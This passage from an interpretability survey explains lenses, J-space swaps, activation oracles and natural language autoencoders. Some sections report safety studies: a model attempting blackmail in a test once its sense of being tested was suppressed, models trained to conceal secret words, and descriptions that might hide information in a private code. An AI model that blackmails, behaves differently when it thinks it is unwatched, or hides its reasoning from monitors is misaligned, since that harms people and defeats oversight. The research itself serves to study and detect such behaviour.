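$\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)$ is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors, which describes how they spread out across the vocabulary. Suppose that words vary independently, and equally, along $(1,0)$ for language and $(1,1)$ for gender. The two directions are 45° apart by the ordinary measure. But

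$$\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&2\end{pmatrix},$$

so their causal inner product is $(1,-1)\cdot(1,1)=0$, and they count as perpendicular.

This measure doesn't depend on the coordinates. Multiplying every unembedding and concept direction by a matrix $A$ changes the covariance to $A\,\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)A^\top$, and the two changes cancel. Multiplying the direction that measures a concept by $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}$ also gives the direction to add to change that concept. In LLaMA-2, adding the direction for "female" after "Long live the" made "queen" the most likely next word. In the same kind of test, adding it didn't affect the choice between "king" and "King".

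Other formulas also satisfy the rule, though, because it leaves one number free for each dimension. Park and colleagues say they have no principle for choosing these numbers, so they set them all to 1. Their theory also covers only the last layer.

### Categories and hierarchies

Some concepts, such as being an animal, have no natural opposite. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) extends the theory to these concepts by giving each one a vector instead of just a direction. A category with $k$ members then forms a *simplex*, the simplest shape with $k$ corners. Three members form a triangle, and four, such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish, form a tetrahedron. The theory also predicts that the step from "animal" to "mammal" is perpendicular to the vector for "animal", because choosing a kind of animal shouldn't change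 how likely the text is to be about an animal.

Park and colleagues found this pattern in Gemma for 957 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) extends the finding to languages. Three Germanic languages formed a triangle and four formed a tetrahedron, with similar languages closer together. Both shapes were roughly perpendicular to the direction for the whole family.

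These shapes are weaker evidence than they seem. According to *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the same right angles and simplices appear almost everywhere, including where the theory gives no reason to expect them. Any three points not on one line form a triangle, and in a space with thousands of dimensions, unrelated directions are almost always nearly perpendicular. The distances between similar languages are more informative, because random vectors wouldn't produce them.

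### A standard description of a shape

Descriptions of shapes differ in which transformations leave them unchanged, as do the versions of the linear representation hypothesis that Yao and colleagues compare. The table shows how an invertible linear map affects several descriptions. Two models that behave identically can still differ by such a map at the last layer.

| Description | Example | Does it survive? |
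|---|---|---|
| Topology | a closed loop or an open path | yes |
| Dimensions of the flat space around the shape | two for a circle, six for the character curve | yes |
| Order of points along the shape | Tuesday lies between Monday and Wednesday | yes |
| Ordinary distances | all neighbouring days are equally far apart | no |
| Distances by the causal inner product | how far apart two unembedding vectors are | yes |

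Doubling the first coordinate turns the circle of days into an ellipse. The distance between Monday and Tuesday grows from 0.87 to 1.09, and the distance between Tuesday and Wednesday grows from 0.87 to 1.70. A simplex keeps even less of its shape. A linear map and a shift can turn any triangle into any other, so only the number of corners is preserved.

Topology is the most robust of these descriptions, but it requires first deciding which states belong to the shape. If only states that occur in real text count, the days of the week may form seven separate clusters, which become a loop only when someone connects them.

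Distances could also come from the model's behaviour. One of the measures that Wurgaft and colleagues define gives a small step $v$ from the activation $h$ the squared length

$$v^\top J(h)^\top g\,J(h)\,v,$$

where the matrix $J(h)$ describes how fast the outputs change as the activation changes, and $g$ measures distance between outputs. A change of coordinates alters $v$ and $J(h)$ in ways that cancel, so this length stays the same in middle layers too. Any step that doesn't affect the measured output has length zero, however, so the measure ignores whatever the model stores for later use. Wurgaft and colleagues add a small amount of ordinary distance to keep every length above zero, and this part does depend on the coordinates.

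The most readable description of a shape is a *parametrisation*, which gives each point a value such as "42 characters". A linear map moves the points but doesn't change their values. The shape alone doesn't determine these values. A circle has no natural starting point or direction, so someone who found the ring of days of the week without knowing any words could start numbering from any day and go in either direction.

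## How much of an activation can be read as words from the model's vocabulary?

A person has to name the points in a ring of seven, because nothing in the ring shows which one is Monday. But one part of a language model, the unembedding, does link directions to names, by scoring every token in the vocabulary after the last layer. Several methods, known as lenses, apply the unembedding to activations from middle layers and return a ranked list of tokens. Lenses don't need the labelled examples that probes require, and their results already come with names, which dictionary features lack.

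### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The *logit lens*, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, skips all the remaining layers. It takes the activation $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$, rescales it as the model would before its output step, and multiplies it by the matrix $W_U$, whose rows are the unembedding vectors:

$$\text{logit lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)\right).$$

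An early layer's activation can be read as words from the model's vocabulary because what the layer adds to the residual stream may still be there at the end. Wu and colleagues relied on this idea to find English words in Llama-3's middle layers while the model processed Chinese.

Using the logit lens assumes that a concept in a middle layer already lies along the direction it will have at the output. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes evidence against this. Activations differ more when more layers separate them. The lens is also biased towards certain tokens, unreliable in early layers, and fails completely on some models, including BLOOM and OPT.

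The *tuned lens*, from 2023, corrects for this drift. It uses a linear map plus a constant for each layer, trained so that the resulting probabilities match the model's final output. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), for example, starts each map as the logit lens and adjusts it to minimise the KL divergence from that output. But a map trained this way can predict the final output even when the layer does not yet contain it. If activations about Mars usually lead to the word "red", a tuned lens can learn to return "red" whenever Mars is present, even in a layer where the model has not yet computed the colour.

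Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, saw this happen in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. On a question that leads to "red" by way of Mars, the tuned lens returned "red" from layer 38 onwards, with layers numbered from 0 to 100 by depth. The logit lens returned meaningless fragments such as "vah" below layer 58, then "Mars" and then "red" in later layers. Their own method, the Jacobian lens, returned "color", then "Mars", then "red". They also found that the tuned lens predicts the output better than the logit lens in early layers almost entirely because it adds the same constant for every text.

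### The Jacobian lens

The *Jacobian lens* ranks tokens by how much a small change in the activation would make the model more likely to write them, now or later. A Jacobian is a matrix of rates of change. For example, if raising the second entry of an activation by 0.01 raises the first entry of the final vector by 0.03, the matrix has a 3 in its first row and second column.

The Jacobian for a single prompt depends heavily on the task in that prompt. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025) computed Jacobians for individual inputs and found that many of the Jacobians' strongest directions matched concepts related to the most likely next token. Averaging over many prompts removes most of this dependence. Suppose a model has a direction for France. On a prompt about capitals, a small push along it raises the score of "Paris" by 3 and the score of "France" by 1. On a prompt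 about languages, it raises "French" by 3 and "France" by 1. Over ten such prompts, each about a different fact about France, the average increase is 1 for "France" and only 0.3 for each of the other words.

Gurnee and colleagues average over a thousand prompts of 128 tokens each. For each layer, they compute

$$J_\ell = \text{average of }\; \frac{\partial h_L^{(u)}}{\partial h_\ell^{(s)}} \;\text{ over all prompts and positions } s \le u.$$

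Here $h_\ell^{(s)}$ is the activation at position $s$, and $h_L^{(u)}$ is the final vector at the same position or a later one. They then use this one matrix in place of all the remaining layers:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\right).$$

If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens. Each token $y$ also has a direction in the middle layer, $v_y = J_\ell^\top\gamma(y)$, called its *lens vector*. Apart from the rescaling, the token's score is the dot product of $v_y$ and the activation.

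Including later positions matters because a model often retrieves a concept well before it uses the word. After "Michael Jordan", the next word is rarely "basketball", but "basketball" may well come up later. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic requested from an outside researcher, reports that versions of the lens restricted to the current position scored only slightly better than the logit lens.

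To compare the three lenses, Gurnee and colleagues wrote six sets of prompts that require an intermediate concept found in neither the prompt nor the answer. The Jacobian lens ranked that concept higher than the other two did on all six sets, although it beat the logit lens only modestly on two. It was the worst of the three at predicting the next token, which is a different task. Its word lists are mostly noise in the first third of the layers and become predictions of the next token in the last few, so the lens is useful from about layer 38 to layer 92.

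### The J-space

A model's vocabulary has more tokens than its activations have dimensions, so combinations of lens vectors can produce any activation at all. Gurnee and colleagues therefore restrict the combinations. Their *J-space* contains only the points of the form

$$\sum_{y\in S} c_y v_y, \qquad c_y \ge 0,$$

where $S$ is a set of at most $k$ tokens. They usually set $k$ to 25 or less, because beyond about 25 vectors, adding another one typically improves the reconstruction of an activation no more than adding a random direction does. The J-space part of an activation is the nearest point of this form, which a search procedure finds approximately. The remainder is whatever is left after subtracting that point.

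To exchange one concept for another, they use a *lens swap*. It finds the strengths $c$ of two lens vectors that best fit the activation, exchanges them, and leaves everything else alone. With the two vectors as the columns of $V$, and $\sigma$ for the exchange,

$$h' = h + V\left(\sigma(c)-c\right).$$

For example, if the lens vectors for "Soccer" and "Rugby" are $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$, a swap turns the activation $(3,\,0.5,\,2)$ into $(0.5,\,3,\,2)$.

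In one experiment, researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" ranked high in the lens just before the model answered "Soccer". When they swapped "Soccer" for "Rugby" at every position, the model answered "Rugby". This is not very surprising, because lens vectors are defined as the directions that make the model more likely to write a word.

A stricter test uses concept vectors found without the lens. The researchers recorded the activation just before the model's reply to "Tell me about" followed by a concept, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They split the resulting vector into a J-space part, built from 16 lens vectors, and a remainder. The J-space part typically accounted for only 6% to 7% of the vector's variance. They then repeated the experiment across fourteen categories, such as sports, countries and animals, and counted how often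 the new item reached the model's top five answers.

| What the researchers swapped | New item in the top five |
|---|---|
| Pure lens vectors | 88% |
| J-space part of the concept vector | 59% |
| Remainder of the concept vector | 5% |

The 5% fell to zero when the researchers held the concept's lens strengths at their original values, so even the remainder's small effect had passed through the J-space. They scaled all the changes to the same size, but a part with 6.5% of the variance is naturally only about a quarter as long as the rest. The comparison therefore shows that the J-space part is far more effective for its size, but not that it produces most of the effect at its natural strength.

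Lens vectors also affect what the model writes later, not only its next word. When the researchers added the vector for "lightning" to the user's message and asked the model whether it detected an implanted thought, it did not name lightning until the question called for an answer.

### Steps the model doesn't write down

To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to first identify the animal as a spider. "Spider" appeared in the lens at middle layers, and swapping it for "ant" changed Claude Sonnet 4.5's answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, swapping the unspoken concept for a random one from the same category produced the matching answer in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

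The lens vector for "spider" might contain some of the vector for "8", in which case the swap would change the answer directly. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by swapping at different depths. Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swaps of the answer, which suggests the model uses the concept before it computes the answer. The reviewer finds this persuasive, but in a replication on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, the two swaps worked about equally well on some prompts.

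The same split gave a less clear result for reasoning than for naming. On 90 questions, the J-space part of a separately fitted probe changed the answer in 61% of trials, about as often as pure lens vectors did. The remainder changed the answer in 28% of trials, and in 6% when the J-space strengths were held fixed.

Other examples involve planning and arithmetic. After the line "The soldier marched into the night", the lens showed "fight" before the model had written any of the next line, which ended "the coming fight". Replacing "fight" with "light" made the model write "morning light", changing the word before the rhyme as well. For "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7", the values 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of Opus 4.5's lens at successively later layers.

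If these vectors work like variables in a program, the same swap should work whatever the model does with the concept next. Gurnee and colleagues swapped "France" for "China" in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and the model answered correctly for China each time. They extended this to 16 such questions about countries, months, animals and numbers. The swap produced the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. It worked in 42 of 48 trials for countries but in none for numbers. It mostly failed where the original concept had been weak in the lens, so the model may compute with small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them along directions that don't match the number tokens. All these swaps affect only a single run and leave the facts stored in the model's weights unchanged.

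### What still works when the J-space is suppressed

The model doesn't use the J-space for some tasks, even when the relevant word is in it. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage, and it detected when a French sentence interrupted the text.

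A similar division appears in the line-break task from Anthropic's earlier work on character counts. When the model only had to break lines at the right width, no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping numbers had no effect. When the model was asked how long a line was, numbers did appear, and a swap changed its answer from 46 to 65. Claude therefore seems to use its character-counting curve to break lines without involving the J-space.

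In a broader test, the researchers removed the ten most active lens vectors at every position across a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to write. Sonnet 4.5 could still answer multiple-choice questions, judge sentiment and grammar, find the odd one out in a list and copy answers from a passage. Its accuracy on questions with an unspoken step fell almost to zero in the strongest version of the test. Its performance on translation, summaries, analogies, trivia and sonnets dropped below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5. Its performance on maths problems fell much less when it could write out its working, presumably because the text then held the intermediate results.

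Gurnee and colleagues describe the surviving tasks as automatic and the others as flexible, but they can't predict which kind a new task will be. The form of the answer may also matter, since most of the surviving tasks ask for a choice or for words already in the text, while most of the damaged ones require the model to produce words of its own, which lens vectors promote.

### The workspace claim

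Gurnee and colleagues argue that the J-space acts as a *global workspace*, a small shared store that many separate processes can write to and read from. The term comes from a neuroscientific theory of consciousness, but Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether a model has experiences. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache discuss the comparison with people.

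The weights provide some evidence for sharing. In the middle layers, the next MLP amplifies lens vectors up to about ten times as strongly as random directions, but it does not amplify the output directions of single neurons in this way. The store also seems to be small. As the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words read so far ranked among the top 25 lens tokens in at least one layer, and only one or two did in any given layer.

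Lens vectors probably only approximate the directions the model shares. In the early part of the useful range, MLPs amplified the sparse-autoencoder features most closely aligned with the J-space even more strongly than they amplified the lens vectors. The reviewer accepts that models have something like a working memory, and calls the lens a useful but noisy way to reach it.

### What the other nine-tenths may hold

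The J-space never explained more than 10% of the variance of Sonnet 4.5's activations beyond what random directions explained. It can still have a large effect on reasoning, as it does, because variance measures how widely activations spread, not how later layers use them. Suppose an activation has two independent coordinates, the first has three times the standard deviation of the second, and later layers read only the second. The second coordinate then accounts for 10% of the variance but determines the whole output. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) proves that directions selected by averaging Jacobians can explain any share of the variance.

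Some of the remainder tracks details of the text's format. Gurnee and colleagues compared dictionary features with the lens and found that those outside the J-space included one for the first digit of a page range in a citation and one for section headings in academic papers. Leaving out features that only promote the next word, at most about 15% of features in any layer pointed mainly along a few lens vectors.

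The remainder also holds properties that ordinary words can name. A past-tense sentence moved a probe for tense by six standard deviations, even after the researchers removed the probe's J-space part, yet "past" stayed far down the lens's list. But telling the model to imagine that some JavaScript code was Python raised "python" in the lens and hardly moved the corresponding probe. A short list of words can therefore include what the model was told to imagine and omit what it detected in the text.

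Averaging explains part of what the lens misses. Ostrow and colleagues show that the response of the averaged Jacobian to a direction $v$ of length 1 is a product of three factors,

$$\lVert J_\ell v\rVert = a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v).$$

Here $a$ is the average size of the direction's effect, $\rho_\tau$ measures how consistent the effect is across later token positions, and $\rho_c$ measures how consistent it is across contexts. Both $\rho_\tau$ and $\rho_c$ lie between 0 and 1. If a direction makes "yes" more likely in half of all contexts and less likely by the same amount in the other half, $\rho_c$ is zero and the lens cannot detect the direction, however much the model depends on it.

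### One word at a time

The lens has one vector per token, so it can only identify concepts that a single token can express. In a test where Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive, the lens showed the fragment "black". "Prompt injection" appears as two separate entries. The lens also doesn't show how the entries relate, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" could all appear without indicating that the spider has eight legs.

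Gurnee and colleagues extended the method to about 12,700 common words with a *template lens*. For each word, they averaged the activations at the end of passages that the word would naturally continue, then looked for the direction that best separates these from the activations for other words. The new vectors worked about equally well for concepts of one to four tokens. Swapping the vector for "Tchaikovsky" with the one for "Beethoven" changed the model's answer about the nationality of *Swan Lake*'s composer from Russian to German. But like the tuned lens, this lens sometimes skips ahead to the answer, and someone still has to choose its vocabulary. A further version trains two more models to describe activations in phrases, so it is closer to a verbalizer, a model that translates activations into text.

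A list of tokens also depends on how the model's designers divided up text. Qwen's vocabulary includes Chinese tokens for whole phrases. The reviewer and two colleagues found one that means "what does it mean" in the lens output for ambiguous sentences, such as an unfinished line of verse. Subtracting it and three similar tokens made the model worse at working out the context. A model could represent the same step without a token for it, and the lens would then have no token to display.

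### Many lists for one activation

Computing the lens involves no random seed, so the same model and prompts always give the same matrix. The matrix changes fairly little with the choice of prompts, and ten prompts were enough for the lens to outperform the other two in Anthropic's tests. In this respect, the lens is more reproducible than a sparse autoencoder.

Turning an activation into a short list of words is less well determined. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the limit $k$ is somewhat arbitrary and that many combinations of lens vectors can give the same activation. The coherence condition for sparse dictionaries guarantees a unique list of 25 directions only if every pair of directions in the dictionary has a similarity below 0.02, and the vectors for "big" and "bigger" are almost certainly more similar than that. Ranking tokens by score also gives a different list from searching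 for the best combination, because the ranking can fill up with near-synonyms.

The J-space also depends on the choice of coordinates, although the ranked list doesn't. If an invertible matrix $A$ changes every activation from $h$ to $Ah$, the averaged Jacobian becomes $J_\ell A^{-1}$, and the product $J_\ell h$ stays the same. Lens vectors are directions for measuring, in the sense of Yao and colleagues, so each vector $v$ becomes $A^{-\top}v$. But the J-space and the swaps use them as directions to add, and those would have to become $Av$. If $A$ doubles the first coordinate, the vector $(1,1)$ becomes $(0.5,1)$ under the first rule and $(2,1)$ under the second. The two rules agree when $A$ is a rotation but not when it stretches the space, so equivalent models could divide the same state differently into a J-space part and a remainder.

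The reviewer sees nothing "canonical" about the approach, and expects that probes, sparse autoencoders and other methods can reach the same working memory.

### Tests by other researchers

Lens vectors have reliably promoted their words in tests. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) added them halfway through 19 language models with 410 million to 14 billion parameters. In 18 of the models, this ranked the intended word first among 1,500 candidates for at least 92% of the 300 words tested. In Qwen3-8B, the figure was only 52% at that depth, but adding the vectors at a later layer raised it to 98.7%. This effect is close to how the method defines the vectors, and the experiment doesn't test whether the models reason with them.

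The more ambitious findings have had fewer tests. The reviewer's team reproduced several of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, using a lens made from 25 prompts. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, a LessWrong post, reports that replication failed on a much older and smaller model, and nobody yet knows how the proposed workspace changes with model size. The workspace may also depend on training. In Ouro-2.6B, which passes each text through the same layers repeatedly, the name of a passage's language was easier to read when the task required it. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) reports that this difference disappeared in a version trained further on reasoning, where the name was always readable.

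The Jacobian lens's advantage over the logit lens can be small in practice. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) looked for prompts on which the model Minerva-7B has the true answer internally but doesn't give it. The Jacobian lens found 25 and the logit lens found 21. The four extra cases depended on a cutoff at rank 10. In those cases, the true answer ranked 8th or 9th with the Jacobian lens and 17th to 21st with the logit lens.

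In Anthropic's blackmail safety test, Sonnet 4.5 said the situation was a test in 71% of runs and attempted blackmail in none of 180. After the researchers removed the lens vectors for words such as "fake" and "simulation", it mentioned a test in only 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. The reviewer suspects that part of this change came simply from preventing the model from writing those words, since what it writes affects what it does next.

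Anthropic also used the lens to detect unspoken awareness of being tested, by comparing the scores of "fictional" and "simulation" with those of a hundred unrelated words. On Opus 4.6, this measure agreed fairly well with a verbalizer: 85% of the time, it ranked a case the verbalizer had flagged above one it hadn't. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tested whether the measure could predict when a model built for studying such awareness would produce a particular marker. Anthropic's word list got a median score of 0.53 across four benchmarks, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing. A longer list raised the score to 0.72 with the same model and lens, so the result depended heavily on the choice of words.

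## How is an activation translated into sentences and back?

A sentence can express how concepts relate, which a lens's list of words leaves out. Since 2024, researchers have used language models as verbalizers to write such sentences from activations.

### Putting an activation into a prompt

The simplest verbalizers need no training. A researcher can overwrite the vector for any token in a prompt with an activation from another run. Suppose we copy the activation at "Italy" in "the World Cup winner Italy" and use it to replace the vector for "x" in the prompt "The official currency of x". If the activation identifies the country, the model should continue with "is the euro".

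*Patchscopes* (2024) defines each experiment by the prompt, position, model and layer that an activation comes from, and the prompt, position, model and layer that it moves to. The logit lens is the special case in which the activation moves straight to the last layer. SelfIE, another 2024 method, also has a model describe its own activations without extra training. In *LatentQA* (2024), Pan, Chen and Steinhardt call Patchscopes and SelfIE brittle, because activations from inside a model differ from the token vectors it normally receives as input.

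### Training on questions with known answers

Pan and colleagues therefore trained the verbalizer. They started with an instruction such as "Be a pirate", followed by a question such as "What color is the sky?" A second language model then wrote questions and answers about how the assistant would behave, such as "How will the assistant speak?" and "Like a pirate". The verbalizer, a copy of Llama-3-8B, took activations from layer 15 as input, followed by one of these questions, and learned to predict the answer. The dataset had 16,732 items.

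A verbalizer that receives the activations for "Be a pirate" can simply read off the word "pirate". For part of the training, Pan and colleagues therefore supplied only the activations from the question about the sky. These activations still contain some information about the instruction, because attention has moved it forward.

They tested the verbalizer on facts about things named in a text. Its training questions had not covered any of these facts. The scores are averages over the first 15 layers.

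| What the question asks for | Patchscopes | Linear probe | Trained verbalizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A country's currency | 24% | 18% | 87% |
| The country a food comes from | 36% | 5% | 69% |
| An athlete's position | 51% | 76% | 65% |
| An athlete's sport | 29% | 54% | 90% |
| The company behind a product | 28% | 59% | 72% |
| A star's constellation | 25% | 18% | 39% |

The verbalizer may extract only "Italy" from the activation and supply "euro" from its own training, just as the probe trained on analogies may have supplied "peso" for "Mexico". These scores therefore don't show that the activation contains the currency.

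*Activation oracles* extend this approach to more kinds of question. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, write a prompt with a placeholder token for each activation, such as "Layer 18: ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?" After the oracle's second layer, they add the activation $v$ to the oracle's own vector $h$ at the placeholder, scaled to the same length:

$$h' = h + \lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}.$$

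If $h = (3, 4)$, which has length 5, and $v = (0, 20)$, then $v$ is scaled to $(0, 5)$ and added to $h$, giving $(3, 9)$. The scaling lets one oracle read activations of very different lengths.

Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracle on about a million examples of three kinds. Some were Pan and colleagues' questions about instructions, and others were yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a statement is true. In the rest, the oracle had to predict the words just before or after the activations. This task needs no labels and works with any text.

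One test used models that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The word was not in the prompt, but the oracle named it 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looks inside the model. On a test with hidden instructions, the figures were 59% and 52%. But oracles can be less useful in practice. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that their answers are often vague and may only paraphrase nearby text. *Building Better Activation Oracles* reports modest gains from better training data.

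### Natural language autoencoders

Training on known answers limits a verbalizer to properties that researchers can already label. A *natural language autoencoder* avoids this by checking whether a description contains enough information to rebuild the activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues developed the method at Anthropic and described it in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (May 2026).

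The method uses two further copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation $h$ in place of one token in a fixed prompt, and writes a description $z$ of a few short paragraphs. The *reconstructor* keeps only the layers up to the one that $h$ came from. It reads the description inside another fixed prompt, and a learned linear map plus a constant turns its activation at the last token into a vector $R(z)$. Training adjusts both copies to minimise

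$$\mathcal{L} = \text{average of } \lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2$$

over many activations and descriptions. The fraction of variance explained compares this error with that of always guessing the average activation $\bar h$:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\text{average of }\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}.$$

The researchers first scale all vectors to length 1, so the squared error between $h$ and $R(z)$ equals 2 minus twice their cosine similarity. With a similarity of 0.9, the error is 0.2. If guessing the average vector gives an error of 0.8, the fraction of variance explained is $1 - 0.2/0.8 = 0.75$.

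Training the reconstructor is ordinary regression, with descriptions as inputs and activations as targets. The verbalizer needs a different method, because its output consists of separate words and the error can't pass back through them as a gradient. Its training uses reinforcement learning, which makes high-reward outputs more likely. In the version for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and those that lead to a smaller error than the others become more likely.

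Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that training was unstable when both copies started from the original model. The verbalizer had never received a middle-layer activation in place of a word, and it wrote nonsense. They therefore gave Claude Opus 4.5 passages cut off at random points and asked it to list the four or five features that a language model would most need to predict what came next. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from the activation at the end of each passage, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the summary. After this *warm start*, the fraction of variance explained was typically 0.3 to 0.4.

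Reinforcement learning then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8 for autoencoders of three Claude models. Each doubling of the number of training steps added roughly the same amount. For the open model Gemma 3 27B, going from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors.

### Why the text need not be true or readable

Suppose the verbalizer swapped the words "mouse" and "rabbit" in everything it wrote, and the reconstructor swapped them back before doing anything else. Every reconstruction would be the same as before, but a person would read about the wrong animal. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves that no reconstruction score can detect a consistent relabelling of this kind. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) makes the related objection that a description can identify an activation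 without correctly explaining what it does.

Two features of the training keep the text readable. The verbalizer learns to write English summaries during the warm start, and a penalty on the KL divergence from the warm-started verbalizer discourages it from drifting from that style. In early experiments without the warm start, some runs produced garbled text while the fraction of variance explained went up.

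Readable descriptions could still carry information in a private code, for example in the choice of synonyms. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by paraphrasing descriptions, reordering their points and translating them into French. These changes made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the text. Denamganaï tested two released autoencoders by giving their descriptions to an outside reconstructor. It did no worse than the original reconstructor for Qwen2.5-7B, but there was some sign of a private code for Gemma 3 12B.

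True information can also fail to increase the average reward. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four equally likely activations, $(1,0)$, $(-1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$. Without a description, a guess of $(1,0)$ has squared errors of 0, 4, 2 and 2, which average 2. The true description "horizontal" leaves only the first two activations, whose errors of 0 and 4 also average 2. Every other guess of length 1 has the same average error in both cases, so the verbalizer gains no reward on average by ruling out half the possibilities.

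Their alternative, Flow-NLA, trains the reconstructor to remove noise from a copy of the activation, using the description. If the noisy copy lies halfway between $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, the description "horizontal" shows which of the two is correct, and the verbalizer receives a reward for it. On three open models, Flow-NLA kept most of the gains in useful information and limited the growth of *confabulations*, specific but false statements.

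### Changing a poem by editing a description

The reconstructor turns text into activations, so people can edit a description and apply the change to the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model normally ended the next line with "rabbit". Descriptions of the activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit before the model had written any of the second line.

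The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in one of these descriptions, along with "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They passed the original and edited texts through the reconstructor and subtracted the first result from the second to get a direction $\Delta$. They then added it to the real activation at the line break, with a chosen strength $\alpha$:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}.$$

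For example, if the reconstructions are $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(0.8, 0.6)$, then $\Delta = (0.2, -0.2)$. If the activation has length 10 and $\alpha = 0.5$, the step has length 5 and is about $(3.5, -3.5)$. Using the difference leaves the rest of the activation in place, including whatever the description omitted.

When the edit was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared and the most common endings were "mouse" and "house". One line became "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The edit succeeded only about half the time, and some of the other outputs were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked consistently on Claude Haiku 3.5, with an autoencoder for the layer where earlier research had located the planning.

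The direction might make the word "mouse" more likely regardless of what the model was planning. A second experiment avoids this problem. The user asked for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in five descriptions of the same activation and averaged the resulting directions. Adding this average at one token made odd answers more common than adding a random direction did, although the edit never mentioned odd numbers.

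Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captures what the model believes about the reward. Šekrst and Geld point out that the model may instead be reacting to the direction as it would to a new instruction that penalises even numbers. The experiment shows that the edited text can affect the model's choice, but the result fits both readings. The behaviour is fragile, since the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

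### Describing differences between activations

The verbalizer is trained only on whole activations, but it also accepts sums and differences of them. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) tested this on four open models. They applied the word-vector arithmetic of "king" minus "man" plus "woman" to activations and had the verbalizer describe the result.

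At the best token position, 80% to 87% of the descriptions named the answer ("queen" in the example), and they almost never named the subtracted word. The activation for the last word added ("woman") might sometimes have been enough on its own to suggest the answer, so the researchers looked separately at analogies where descriptions of that activation never mentioned it. For these analogies, descriptions of the combined vector still named the answer 77% to 82% of the time.

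This makes it possible to describe how further training has changed a model. The researchers gave the same prompt to an original model and to a version trained to conceal a secret word, then subtracted one activation from the other. For most of the altered models, at least one of four descriptions of the difference named the secret word at some token positions. The most informative positions came before the user's message, so the method doesn't need a question about the secret. Rewarding the verbalizer for naming the secret words of six altered models raised its success rate at naming those of seven new ones from 9.2% to 35.8% for Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 5.9% to 10.0% for Gemma 3 12B.

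An autoencoder works on altered versions of its model only if they haven't changed too much. Reconstruction held up well for lightly retrained versions of three of the models. In Llama 3.3 70B, the fraction of variance explained fell by 0.24 to 0.39 on prompts about the secret word. The autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B was useless on a version of that model with extensive further training on code.

Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, also gave a verbalizer the directions of sparse-autoencoder features and sometimes got reasonable labels. But when they passed labels from other methods to the reconstructor, the resulting vectors were almost never close to the features. They suspect a flaw in their approach, since a single feature is not a typical activation. The reconstructor may also work well only on text in the style it was trained on.

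### One activation, many descriptions

These descriptions aren't canonical, because the verbalizer picks its words at random. Describing one activation twice usually produces two different texts.

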